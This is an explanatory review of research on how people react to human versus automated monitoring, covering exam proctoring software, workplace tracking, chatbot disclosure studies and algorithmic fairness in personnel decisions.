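# Public acceptance of automated and human monitoring, and what it implies for AI oversight

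## What changes when a machine does the watching

Monitoring is the regular observation of people's conduct by someone who can act on what they see. Teachers monitor exams, employers monitor calls and keystrokes, and police forces monitor streets. Until recently, people did most of this observation themselves. In automated monitoring, software analyses the data and picks out cases that seem to need attention, whether or not a person checks them afterwards. Some psychologists who compare the two have found that people mind the software less, while others have found that it makes people feel less free. These results are hard to reconcile, partly because "human" and "automated" each cover very different arrangements. Exams are a useful example because universities monitor them both ways.

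### The monitoring chain

For 133 years Princeton University left its exam rooms unsupervised. Under an Honor Code dating from 1893, students pledged not to cheat and to report classmates who did. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that the faculty voted on May 11, 2026, with one member against, to put instructors in the room from July 1. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026) sets out the new procedure. The instructor watches the room (data collection), judges whether a student who looks down is looking at a phone (analysis), and notes and reports what she saw (flagging). The student-run Honor Committee weighs her testimony by the standards it applies to any other witness (review) and decides the case (action), which the student can appeal. These five steps make up the monitoring chain, and at Princeton people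 carry out all of them.

Suppose the student sits the same exam at home under Proctorio, a monitoring program used at several American universities. Proctorio records her on video. According to Brigham Young University's *Proctorio FAQ* for instructors, the program then analyses the footage, flags each moment when her behaviour crosses a threshold the instructor set beforehand, and adds up the flags into a suspicion level. Cal State Fullerton tells its instructors that this level is a percentage, and that the program lists the class from the highest level to the lowest, coloured from red to green. The instructor must review the flagged moments and decide whether they are evidence of cheating. For this last step, Florida State University's *Instructor Honorlock Video Proctoring Guide* (2021), which covers a rival program, tells the instructor to check for earlier violations, meet the student,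 show her the recording and explain how the case can be resolved.

University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* lists flags for a face that is no longer visible, a sound above a certain volume, a right-click, and an attempt to leave the test window. None of these is cheating. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns that a student's movement can set off "false flags". A harmless person, message or action that the monitor wrongly flags is called a false positive. The video may show a face leaving the frame but not the pencil that rolled off the desk. Judging behaviour from recorded data without the circumstances that explain it is called decontextualisation.

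So in the "automated" exam a person sets the thresholds, software flags behaviour, and a person reviews the flags and acts on them. Few real systems fit the common either/or description, as in the University of Michigan's *Current Events* (2022), which defines online proctoring as monitoring by "either a person or an artificial intelligence algorithm". With Honorlock, a live proctor can also interrupt the session, for reasons that range from a second device to a missing shirt. Students can't always tell how much of the process a person will handle. Human review, in which a person examines what the software flagged before anyone acts on it, may be required at one university and optional at another. BYU tells instructors that they need to review all flagged events, while Texas A&M University-Commerce's exam notice tells students only that an algorithm flags suspicious behaviour and that the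 instructor "can" review the recording.

*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes a higher-stakes combination of automated and human monitoring in the Duolingo English Test, which people take online to prove their English proficiency. A model analyses the rhythm of each test-taker's keystrokes for signs of copying from another source. At the setting used in the paper, it would flag about 1% of people who were not copying. A human proctor then searches the recording for independent evidence and makes the final decision.

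The experiments have the same ambiguity. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, asked 215 business students to weigh two job offers from firms that monitored staff with badges that track social interactions. The badges worked the same way at both firms, but an algorithm controlled them at one and a human analyst at the other. In the laboratory part of another experiment in the paper, the "human" condition was an algorithm with a person overseeing it. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, used a similar design in one of four studies. They asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their completed calls. Varying only the analyst is good experimental practice, but it means that a finding about "algorithmic surveillance" may concern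 only one step in the monitoring. Such a finding does not carry over directly to a student who is watched by a camera in her bedroom instead of an instructor at the front of a hall.

### Feelings, behaviour and rights

Perceived intrusiveness is how much a person feels that monitoring invades her privacy or personal space. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Some exam programs make a student pan her webcam around the room before she starts. She may find this deeply intrusive, but it takes only a minute, and she can then take the exam as she likes.

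Perceived autonomy is how far people feel that their actions are their own choice and not dictated by the monitor. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who said of exam software, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She is complaining more about what she has to do with her body than about what the camera sees. Feeling controlled and feeling intruded on tend to occur together, and the questionnaires do not separate them cleanly. On their autonomy scale, Schlund and Zitek asked people whether the monitoring made them feel controlled and whether it made them feel too closely observed. The second question could as easily measure intrusiveness.

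The purpose of monitoring also matters to autonomy. Developmental monitoring gives people feedback for their own use, while evaluative monitoring judges them for reward or punishment. A smartwatch that counts steps towards the wearer's own goal is developmental. The same watch becomes evaluative when an insurer uses the count to set a discount, and the wearer can no longer ignore a bike ride that the watch failed to register.

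A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or action because they think someone is or may be watching. It doesn't include a student leaving her phone in her bag because a proctor is present, since the proctor is there to stop phone use. Jarrett and Gordin write that Princeton students had reportedly stopped reporting cheats openly for fear that other students on social media would shame or doxx them (publish their personal details online). The Honor Code required students to report cheating. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* cites a 2025 survey by the campus newspaper in which 44.6% of seniors said they knew of violations and had chosen not to report them, although that figure alone doesn't show whether they were motivated by fear, loyalty or indifference. A chilling effect also differs from a loss of perceived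 autonomy, since people can feel controlled without changing their behavior, or go quiet out of habit without feeling controlled.

Acceptance is what people say or show they will put up with, so a worker can accept a system she finds intrusive because she needs the job. Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Examining the Examiners*, surveyed 127 people in 2024 who had taken remotely proctored exams. About 77% thought the software struck a reasonable balance between privacy and exam integrity, compared with 41% in a similar survey from 2020. The researchers attributed the increase to the convenience of remote exams and to growing resignation about privacy. These reasons are very different, because people who are resigned to losing privacy still mind losing it.

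Legitimacy concerns the authority's right to watch. Descriptive legitimacy is people's belief that the authority has that right, and normative legitimacy is whether it really does. The Princeton students who opposed proctoring argued that students should behave honourably and that they and the faculty should trust each other, as the 1893 compact supposed. That is hardly a complaint about privacy. Most of them will presumably accept proctoring by sitting their exams, but still believe that the university should not have put anyone in the room. Whether they are right is the normative question, and counting how many students accept or oppose proctoring may not answer it.

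### How researchers measure reactions

Much of the experimental evidence comes from imagined scenarios. Participants are randomly assigned to read a job description that mentions either an algorithm or a person, and the researchers compare their ratings. Since the descriptions differ only in that detail, a reliable difference between the groups must come from it. The method cannot measure how people feel after six months in the job. Raveendhran and Fast concede that they studied people's reactions when the identity of the tracker was most salient, and that employees may later stop paying attention to it.

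Studies of recalled experience are more realistic but less controlled. Schlund and Zitek asked 107 people to write about one occasion when AI monitored and evaluated them and one when a person did. Participants reported less autonomy under the AI, but the researchers didn't assign the occasions. If the AI memories came mostly from tightly timed work and the human ones from work under a friendly supervisor, the ratings would reflect differences between the jobs as much as differences between AI and human monitoring.

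Laboratory experiments can record how people behave, rather than what they say, when they believe they are being monitored. In two further studies, Schlund and Zitek had students invent theme-park attractions over Zoom while watched by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, the watcher told the group that it was not producing enough ideas. When the students then worked alone, those in the AI condition came up with 6.07 ideas on average and those in the human condition with 8.37. This comparison was flawed because the assistant left and came back to deliver the message aloud, whereas the AI feed stayed throughout and sent text. In the next study, both watchers appeared as a named feed without video and sent the same written message, and the gap narrowed to 6.18 against 7.74. The participants were students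 who took part for course credit or a small gift card, and a bad evaluation had no consequences for them.

Field data come from monitoring already in use, with real consequences. At Duolingo, Belzak and colleagues added fake alerts about innocent test-takers to the proctors' normal workload without the proctors' knowledge. The proctors rejected 50% of the fakes in the first round and 71% after the company revised its guidelines. Few laboratory studies could match that realism. However, the rounds were months apart and used different exam sessions, so Belzak and colleagues could not attribute the whole improvement to the new guidelines. Most field data are even harder to interpret, because an organisation that introduces monitoring tends to change other things at the same time.

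Different measures of acceptance can give opposite results. The survey by Hutchinson and colleagues was favourable to proctoring software, but the roughly 3,500 public reviews they gathered of proctoring browser extensions averaged 1.5 stars out of 5. People with a grievance are the most likely to write reviews, so the ratings probably overstate the anger. In the survey comparison, nearly three quarters of the 2020 respondents were aged 18 to 24, but fewer than one in ten of the 2024 respondents were, so the apparent change in attitudes may partly reflect the difference in age. Hutchinson and colleagues found no difference in privacy attitudes between students and non-students in their own sample, but only about a fifth of that sample were students.

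Opinion polls reach more people but gather less detail from each. According to Bonette, a student representative at Princeton polled 806 students and found that 50.1% favoured proctored exams and 44.9% opposed them. According to the memo to the faculty, the student government's survey showed that a majority "would favor proctoring or are indifferent". Both descriptions can be accurate, but they give rather different impressions of how divided the students were. How people answer a particular question on a particular day is also a poor guide to what they would do.

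### Effect size and the missing option

Researchers usually compare results from studies with different scales using the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the second Zoom study, students rated their autonomy from 1 to 7. The average was 4.61 under the human watcher and 3.91 under the AI, a difference of 0.70. Individual scores typically lay about 1 point from their group's average, so d is also 0.70.

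That is a fairly large effect for psychology, but the groups still overlap a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a student picked at random from the human condition would report more autonomy than one picked from the AI condition about 69 times in 100. The estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 117 participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32, a fairly small effect, to 1.07, a very large one.

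In the job-offer experiment, business students rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 out of 7 for the firm that monitored with an algorithm and 2.66 for the firm that used a human analyst. The effect size is medium, at 0.54, but it measures the gap between the ratings, not how high they are. Both averages fall below the midpoint of the scale, so the students preferred the algorithm but were not keen on either job.

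A study needs a "no monitoring" condition to separate how people react to being monitored from how they react to who or what monitors them. Raveendhran and Fast included one in a later experiment, in which 1,063 American adults imagined running a training team at a consulting firm. The share who liked the situation was 82.4% when the firm did not monitor them, 47.4% when an algorithm analysed their badge data, and 40% to 41% when a human analyst did. Replacing the human analyst with an algorithm therefore raised the share by about 6 or 7 percentage points, and removing the monitoring raised it by another 35.

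The same confusion appears in debates over exam software. The digital-rights group EFF notes that ProctorU, a proctoring company, told the US Senate that humans are better than machines alone at identifying intentional misconduct. That is a reason to prefer human reviewers, but critics also find human proctoring invasive because it lets a stranger watch students in their own homes. Princeton's students, unusually, knew the alternative firsthand because they already took exams with nobody watching.

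## Fear of being judged, and why a machine can feel less intrusive

Even if her manager has no complaint, an employee may sit up straighter and stop chatting to a colleague when he stands behind her, so that he won't think badly of her. Raveendhran and Fast start from this everyday reaction to explain why people accept monitoring by algorithms.

In their account, people know that a human observer can form a bad opinion of them, and they change their behavior to avoid the embarrassment, anxiety or shame that would bring. Having to do this feels like control, even to someone who ends up making a good impression, and people who feel controlled resist the monitoring. If a program monitors them instead, and they assume it holds no opinions, the pressure to change their behavior goes away and they can treat the results as information about themselves.

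The distinction between control and information comes from cognitive evaluation theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed in the 1980s. In this theory, a situation feels controlling when it pushes people towards a particular result, and informational when it gives them useful facts without pushing them. The effect depends on how people perceive the situation, so the explanation rests on what they believe about the program. It would work just as well if a person were secretly reading everything, at least until people found out.

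### An algorithm or an analyst

In their first experiment, Raveendhran and Fast told 117 undergraduates that a start-up had built an app to improve performance on standardised tests. The app recorded how long users spent on each question, how often they switched screens and how they compared with other users. In one version an algorithm analysed the data, and in the other a company analyst did. To rule out other reasons for preferring the algorithm, the researchers said both versions raised performance by 65% and sent feedback by text message. The students then chose which version would track them in the laboratory later that week, and 79.4% chose the algorithm. They also rated their willingness to use each version on a 7-point scale, giving the algorithm 5.10 on average and the analyst 3.81 (d = 0.64).

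After the laboratory session, the students described their experience of being tracked. Two assistants who did not know the hypothesis found worries about judgement in 17% of answers from the algorithm group and 36.4% from the group with human oversight. There were only 91 answers, and the difference was barely statistically significant, so Raveendhran and Fast treat it as initial evidence. The students also had no way to refuse tracking altogether, and they had little to lose by doing badly because the app was a coaching tool.

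The second experiment, the job-offer study described earlier, involved monitoring by an employer, which is less benign. MBA students preferred the company where an algorithm controlled the tracking badges. They also expected to worry less about what other people thought of them (3.95 against 4.70) and to feel more autonomy (2.71 against 2.29) at that company. Raveendhran and Fast used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one difference is explained by others. Students who expected less judgement from the algorithm tended to expect more autonomy, and those who expected more autonomy tended to like the job more.

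That chain is statistically reliable but fairly small. The 95% confidence interval for its contribution runs from 0.07 to 0.19 points, and the gap between the two jobs was 0.88 points, so the chain accounts for about 8% to 22% of the preference. Fear of judgement alone or autonomy alone may explain some of the rest, and some may involve neither. This kind of analysis also can't establish what came first. A student who simply liked the algorithm's job better could have rated everything about it more favourably.

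Even so, the students' worry score of 3.95 for the algorithm's job hardly suggests that they felt free of judgement. They may well have assumed that someone at the company would eventually look at the results.

Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment with a more varied group of adults to test whether the students had preferred the algorithm only because both companies monitored them. This time they added a third company that did no monitoring. Participants preferred that company to both of the others, but between the two that monitored, they again preferred the algorithm, and the same chain of judgement and autonomy appeared in the data. So the preference for algorithms doesn't depend on monitoring being unavoidable.

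### Tracking that people choose for themselves

Many people pay for devices that record their sleep or exercise but dislike being tracked by advertisers. *When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2024) tested whether fear of judgement helps explain this. Across four studies, 2,601 American adults read about products that differed only in whether an algorithm or a person analysed the data and gave feedback.

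In the first study, the product was a smart ring and camera that monitored sleep. People rated it 3.79 out of 7 with an algorithm and 3.05 with a human analyst, and they worried less about judgement from the algorithm (2.02 against 2.81). People showed similar preferences in two studies of fitness watches. Fear of judgement explained an estimated little over a quarter of the preference in the sleep study and just under a fifth in the first watch study, but made no detectable contribution across the whole sample in the second. An unplanned analysis of the second watch study found a contribution among women but not among men, a result that needs further testing before it can be relied on.

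A more persuasive clue from the second watch study is that the less satisfied people were with their own fitness, the more they preferred the algorithm. The theory predicts this, since someone who expects to look bad has more to fear from an observer.

The fourth study found that the preference can reverse. Some participants imagined dance training to lose weight, and others imagined training for the television competition *Dancing with the Stars*, with either an algorithm or an expert coach analysing their movements. For losing weight, people preferred the algorithm (4.39 against 3.84), but for the competition they preferred the coach by a wider margin (5.06 against 4.07, d = 0.57). Raveendhran and Fast suggest that a contestant who will soon face an audience puts up with a coach's judgement because she wants advice from someone who understands the situation. They measured only how desirable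 the product was in this study, so they can't tell whether the contestants feared the coach's judgement less or valued the coach more. Either way, people sometimes seek out human judgement when it comes from someone who can help them.

### What people tell a machine

If people worry less about a machine's opinion, they should tell it things that they would hide from a person. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's Only a Computer* with an animated interviewer that asked people about their sleep, mood and other aspects of their mental health. They told half the participants that the character was fully automated, and the other half that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose its replies. Separately, they varied whether a person really operated the character, so that they could distinguish the effect of what people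 believed from the effect of what was actually happening.

Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation (an average total score of 16.54 against 18.61) and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually operated the interviewer made no difference to either score. The paper gives the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but its own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, which is small to medium. The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed no more than 145, partly because they excluded everyone who did not believe what they were told about the operator.

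These scores describe how people felt about disclosing, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what people disclosed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people also disclosed information more honestly and openly when they thought they were talking only to a computer, in a study the same team published as a journal article with Lucas as lead author. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* gives that study's sample as 239, the same number as in the conference paper. The journal article and the conference paper probably describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

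The human condition was also unusual. Participants were heard by an unseen stranger in the next room, whereas patients can normally see the doctor who is listening. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." Some of the other group's relief may have come from having no hidden listener.

Later results are mixed. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine being asked, at the end of a mental-health consultation, whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. The script was the same for everyone, but the questioner was either a chatbot, a doctor typing through a computer or a doctor in the room. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot. Their willingness to answer was lowest with the chatbot (3.85), higher with the typing doctor (4.23) and highest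 with the doctor in the room (4.78).

This is evidence against a general rule that people open up to machines, but it is a weak test of the earlier result. The comparison closest to the 2014 one, between the chatbot and the typing doctor, showed no statistically significant difference. Many participants also seem to have missed that the doctor was human, since those who read about the typing doctor still tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine (5.12 on a 7-point scale). Participants also imagined the consultation rather than having one. Experiments with physical robots are no more consistent. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one in which people told a human more than they told a humanoid robot, and another in which people felt less tense with the robot.

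In a trial of AI telephone interviewers described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as crime and personal finances, with the AI as with a person. Most of them were equally comfortable with both. Nobody in the first round of the trial preferred the AI, and only six people did in the second.

Chatbot users make much stronger statements in interviews. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), one user said it was easier to tell an automated health diary about private worries "because it is not an actual person". The mothers in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) had turned from Facebook groups to chatbots for some questions. They said that group administrators can see who wrote an "anonymous" post, and that members often judge before they advise. An AI-companion user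 in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) trusted the bot because it would not tell anybody. That last reason is about gossip, since even a friend who kept her low opinion to herself could pass on the secret.

Most of these people had already chosen to confide in a chatbot, so we can't infer much about everyone else from their enthusiasm. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to think of a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with an AI or with a stranger. On average, people expected the stranger to be more judgemental, with a fairly large effect (d = 0.71). The effect was 1.17 among those who then chose to talk to the AI, but those who chose the stranger, about a third of the sample, expected no more judgement from a person than from an AI.

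Shi and colleagues also had many of the participants hold a five-minute text conversation with either a stranger or an AI, regardless of which they had chosen. People who talked to a stranger found them 1.23 points less judgemental than expected, while ratings of the AI improved by only 0.52 points. The gap between the two had been 1.32 points before the conversations, so on these averages a short chat would close about half of it.

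This makes the workplace experiments harder to interpret. Raveendhran and Fast's business students rated the judgement they expected from an analyst they had never met, and people may overestimate how harsh such a person would be. But Shi and colleagues had told the strangers to be supportive, and an analyst looking for mistakes might be as harsh as people fear.

### The people behind the voice assistants

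Outside the laboratory, people can be wrong about whether anyone is listening. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world, some of them contractors, listening to recordings from its Alexa voice assistant to improve the software. That July the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that contractors were listening to Google Assistant recordings, and the Guardian reported the same about Apple's Siri. Some recordings had begun by accident, when a sound other than the activation phrase triggered the device. Apple suspended its programme, apologised, and said it would in future keep recordings only from users who opted in.

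The outcry fits the theory, since people had spoken freely in front of what they took to be a machine and objected when they learned that strangers could hear them. But at least two other things had also gone wrong. The companies had not made it clear to customers that people might listen, and the devices had accidentally recorded conversations when customers did not expect them to be listening. A customer could be angry about the secrecy even if she did not care what a contractor thought of her. She could also object to an accidental recording that only software ever processed.

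To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare customers who knew about the human listeners from the start with customers who found out later, and accidental recordings with intended ones. The 2019 reports include neither comparison. The companies' responses don't help much either, since asking for consent addresses both the secrecy and the human access.

Chatbot users may feel less embarrassed confiding in a program than in a person, yet still worry about who will read what they type. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. One said that he could tell ChatGPT more than he would tell a person, without embarrassment, "because it is a computer program". Another worried that he did not know who was behind the chatbot or who might see what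 he typed. About half wanted to know who could access their conversations, but most took no steps to protect themselves.

### When the program does judge

The theory assumes that a program has no opinion to fear. This is easier to believe of a step counter than of software that decides who gets a job. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 people, of how people present themselves to an AI assessor. If having no human judge removed the pressure to make a good impression, people should describe themselves to an AI much as they would when nobody is assessing them.

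In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 out of 7 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. People described themselves as more analytical to the AI because they believed that an AI values analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants in another study to consider that this belief might be wrong, the difference between the AI and the human assessor disappeared.

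These people evidently thought that the AI had standards, and they tried to meet them. Adjusting one's conduct to get a good evaluation is the middle step of Raveendhran and Fast's mechanism, and here it occurred without a human observer. Goergen and colleagues did not report whether participants felt controlled or afraid, so the other steps may not have occurred. People might find it tiresome to impress an algorithm without feeling the humiliation of failing in front of a person. In a later experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, participants still preferred algorithms when the employer used the tracking to make decisions. It seems that a program can spare people the embarrassment of being judged badly by a person, even when a bad evaluation could still harm them.

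An employee may also expect her manager to read the program's report. None of the experiments above tested this directly by keeping the algorithm the same and varying only whether the manager receives the result. Goergen and colleagues came closest when they told one group that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision. People in this group presented themselves as less analytical than those assessed only by an AI and more analytical than those assessed only by a human, seemingly to please both.

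Older survey research gives some reason to think that people mind a human reading their answers later less than one hearing them in person. Gratch and colleagues describe interviews in which people answered more honestly when they wrote their answer on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope than when they told the interviewer, although they knew someone would eventually read it. But that reader was unlikely to know them, so the finding may not apply to a manager, who knows the employee, has a say in her pay and will see her at work the next day.

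Language models raise a further difficulty because they talk like people. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, cites research in which a more conversational chatbot drew out more personal information but also slightly more answers that made the respondent look good. Gratch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients using an animated character gave more self-flattering answers over time, while those using a text system gave fewer. Both results suggest that people start managing their image again when a machine resembles a companion.

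The results from Shi and colleagues point the other way. Their participants talked to GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 and afterwards rated the AI as even less judgemental than they had expected. Fluent conversation was evidently not enough to make the models seem judgemental, but the researchers had told them to be empathetic. A model that reads an employee's messages and describes her to her manager as "curt with customers" comes much closer to what people fear from a human observer. None of these experiments tested whether people still preferred the machine after seeing a description like that.

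## Fear of being misread, and why a machine can feel more intrusive

An employee may dislike automated monitoring for a reason that has little to do with embarrassment: the software could misjudge her, and she can't explain herself to it. For example, it might describe her as "curt with customers" after she spent the morning taking calls from people who swore at her. A manager at the next desk would have heard the swearing, but the employee may expect the software to miss it.

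Schlund and Zitek base their account on this fear of being misread. They draw on earlier research in which people doubted that algorithms could account for context or for what makes a person unusual. Someone who shares that doubt will avoid even harmless behavior that the program might mistake for misconduct. A student who normally looks at the ceiling to think will stare at the screen instead. She never meant to cheat, but she feels less free because there are fewer things she can safely do.

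A student expects some discretion from a human observer. People tend to overestimate how well others can read their intentions, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency, so she may assume, rightly or wrongly, that a teacher will see she is only thinking.

The last part of the theory is reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. It can lead people to criticise the monitoring, dodge it or do less of what it is supposed to encourage. Raveendhran and Fast also think monitoring feels controlling when people have to adjust their behaviour to it. The disagreement is over whether people have to adjust more to a person or to a program.

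### Students under an "AI Technology Feed"

In Schlund and Zitek's recall study of American adults recruited online, people rated their autonomy lower under the AI (an average of 2.81 out of 7) than under the person (3.32, d = 0.32). They also rated how much they had wanted to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or find an organisation without it. This wish to resist averaged 3.54 for the AI and 2.93 for the person (d = 0.31). Both effects are fairly small, and people had felt rather unfree under both. Lower autonomy ratings accounted statistically for about half the difference in resistance, but Schlund and Zitek acknowledge that they can't be confident which came first. Someone who already resented a system may well remember it as more controlling.

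In the two theme-park experiments on Zoom, Schlund and Zitek counted the students' ideas and also invited feedback on the study, so they could record resistance as it happened. In the first experiment, 30.9% of the 81 students monitored by the supposed "AI Technology Feed" criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the 76 monitored by a research assistant. One student described a misreading, complaining that the AI "went off" when people "were just trying to think of ideas".

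In the second experiment, little differed between the groups except the name on the feed. The gaps in criticism and ideas were both smaller than in the first experiment, but the AI group was still more critical, with 11.7% criticising the monitoring while nobody in the other group did. The AI group also reported less autonomy and felt that the monitoring invaded their privacy more. A machine can evidently seem more intrusive than a person even when both have access to the same material.

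Autonomy only partly explains these results. Students who felt less autonomy were more likely to criticise the monitoring, and the odds roughly tripled with each point lower on the scale. But the 11.7% were only seven students, and because nobody criticised the human watcher, the relationship exists only within the AI group. This finding fits the theory but doesn't establish that autonomy accounts for the difference between the groups.

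Autonomy did not predict the number of ideas. Schlund and Zitek had expected students to hold back effort to regain control, but they now suggest that the AI may have made students uneasy or disrupted their concentration. Distraction would reduce the number of ideas even if students were not resisting.

The watcher's complaint about too few ideas also complicates the results, because every group received it, even productive groups for which it was wrong. Participants may have been reacting partly to an undeserved reprimand from a machine, and the experiments had no comparison group that the watcher praised or left alone. In a fourth study, about imagined call-centre work, the AI's disadvantage disappeared when the monitoring was only for feedback.

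The supposed AI did not analyse anything. This kept the treatment of the two groups similar, but the experiments can't show how students would react to a program whose remarks were accurate. The participants in the Zoom experiments all came from American university samples, with average ages of about 19 and 23. Schlund and Zitek registered their plan for the second experiment in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could follow a conversation.

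None of these three studies measured whether participants expected the AI to misread them. The idea that people expect this comes from other research that Schlund and Zitek cite, including experiments on how people feel about algorithms that make decisions about staff.

### Reduced to a number

Google's People Analytics department once proposed using algorithms to decide on hiring and promotion. Management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected the idea, and the department's head concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions". *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tries to explain reactions like this one. They are puzzling because people generally consider a procedure fair when it is consistent, free of bias and based on accurate information, and an algorithm ought to do well on the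 first two.

Their answer is that people doubt the information. They think an algorithm turns a person into numbers and loses whatever won't convert, such as the way she calmed down a furious client. With those facts missing, it can't put the rest in context either. An employee may believe that the algorithm has nothing against her and still consider its verdict unfair. (Fast is also one of the two authors of *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, so the two lines of research do not come from rival camps.)

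In the first experiment, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the process at 4.21 out of 7 for fairness when an algorithm chose the workers and 4.92 when managers did (d = 0.50). On average, they expected the algorithm to consider more factors than the managers would (7.46 against 5.98) and to give just as much attention to measurable ones such as hours worked. But they expected it to pay less attention to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43), which helped to explain the difference in fairness ratings.

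In another experiment, Newman and colleagues described to 197 undergraduates a performance review in which employees could record a video explaining their results and the problems they had faced. Either a manager or an algorithm would assess the video along with the sales figures. The students still felt more strongly about the algorithm than the manager that it would "reduce me to a number" and lose information about them (4.80 against 4.03 on a scale combining such statements, d = 0.75). They also thought the algorithm would be less fair (3.87 against 4.35) and worse at putting the evidence in context.

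In a further experiment by Newman and colleagues, 213 students prepared for a recorded job interview that they believed could lead to real opportunities. Telling students what the evaluator would look for made them rate a human evaluator as fairer than they did without the explanation, but it did not improve their ratings of an algorithm. Without the explanation, they rated the two similarly. People evidently do not always assume that a human will be fairer than an algorithm, at least when they know nothing about how that person will judge them.

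The effect was much smaller among people considering their own employer. Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 staff at a private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Staff rated its fairness at 3.35 when an algorithm would decide and 3.52 when a human resources team would (d = 0.11). They considered a process somewhat less fair if it emphasised numbers such as hours worked rather than qualities such as leadership (3.30 against 3.58), whether the algorithm or the team applied it. A human manager who relies only on such numbers can apparently cause the same resentment. But staff considered the algorithm less fair than the team even when both were described as emphasising leadership and attitude.

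Adding a person to the process helps only if that person has enough control over the decision. In an experiment about annual bonuses, 189 participants read about different ways of combining human and algorithmic decisions. When an algorithm set the bonuses and staff could adjust them by up to 10%, participants judged the process much as they judged the algorithm alone. They considered it fairer when staff made the decision and could consult the algorithm.

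These experiments concern decisions about pay and jobs, which come after monitoring, and they measured fairness rather than autonomy. The researchers also never told participants that the algorithm was less biased than a manager. Someone with a prejudiced boss might prefer an algorithm even if it considered less context, a possibility Newman and colleagues leave to future research. Their results do support Schlund and Zitek's assumption that many people expect an algorithm to miss things about them that a person would notice.

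### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers do small paid jobs through online platforms, where software often handles much of the supervision. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 crowdworkers in Europe in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy. These attitudes predicted whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance.

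The results also depended on whether workers felt that the system judged them out of context (decontextualisation). When they did, surveillance was more strongly linked to lower trust and fairness, but less strongly linked to privacy concerns. A speculative explanation is that a system that ignores a worker's circumstances also seems to know less about her, which would make it unfair but less of a threat to her privacy. In Schlund and Zitek's second Zoom experiment, the AI did worse on both privacy and autonomy, so it is not yet clear how closely the fear of being misread is related to the feeling of intrusion.

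Van Zoonen and colleagues write that surveillance "undermines" trust, but the workers were not randomly assigned to different amounts of it. Surveying the same people three times can help show which came first, for instance if those who report heavy monitoring in one wave report less trust in a later one, but it can't rule out other causes. A platform that pays badly and rejects good work may also monitor heavily, and its workers would distrust it anyway. Workers who are suspicious by nature may also notice more surveillance. The survey included no comparison with human supervisors, and workers who report an intention to resist may not act on it. Still, these people earn money under such systems, so the survey is evidence that the attitudes found in experiments also occur together in real work.

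### Trying not to look suspicious

University students have complained about automated exam supervision in much the way Schlund and Zitek's theory predicts. Schlund and Zitek quote one student who said of such a system, "what I think is natural, they're going to flag". According to Techdirt's *Instructors And School Administrators Are Somehow Managing To Make Intrusive Testing Spyware Even Worse*, the program Respondus measures things like head movement, mouse clicks and scrolling, and flags students whose behaviour differs from the class norm. A student can't know how much her classmates will scroll, so she can't be sure of staying within the norm even if she isn't cheating.

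More sensitive monitoring doesn't necessarily reassure people, and it can give a nervous student more to worry about. *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020) quotes the company ProctorU, which promoted AI as a way to help human proctors notice shadows, whispers and reflections they would otherwise miss.

The worry distracts students during the exam. The blog Pluralistic (2021) describes a graduate with ADHD who could use only "half her brain" on the questions because she was using the other half to control her fidgeting, in case the software flagged it as suspicious. One person surveyed by Hutchinson and colleagues spent most of the exam making sure their face stayed on camera and nothing looked suspicious. These accounts fit the suggestion that students in the Zoom experiments produced fewer ideas because they were distracted.

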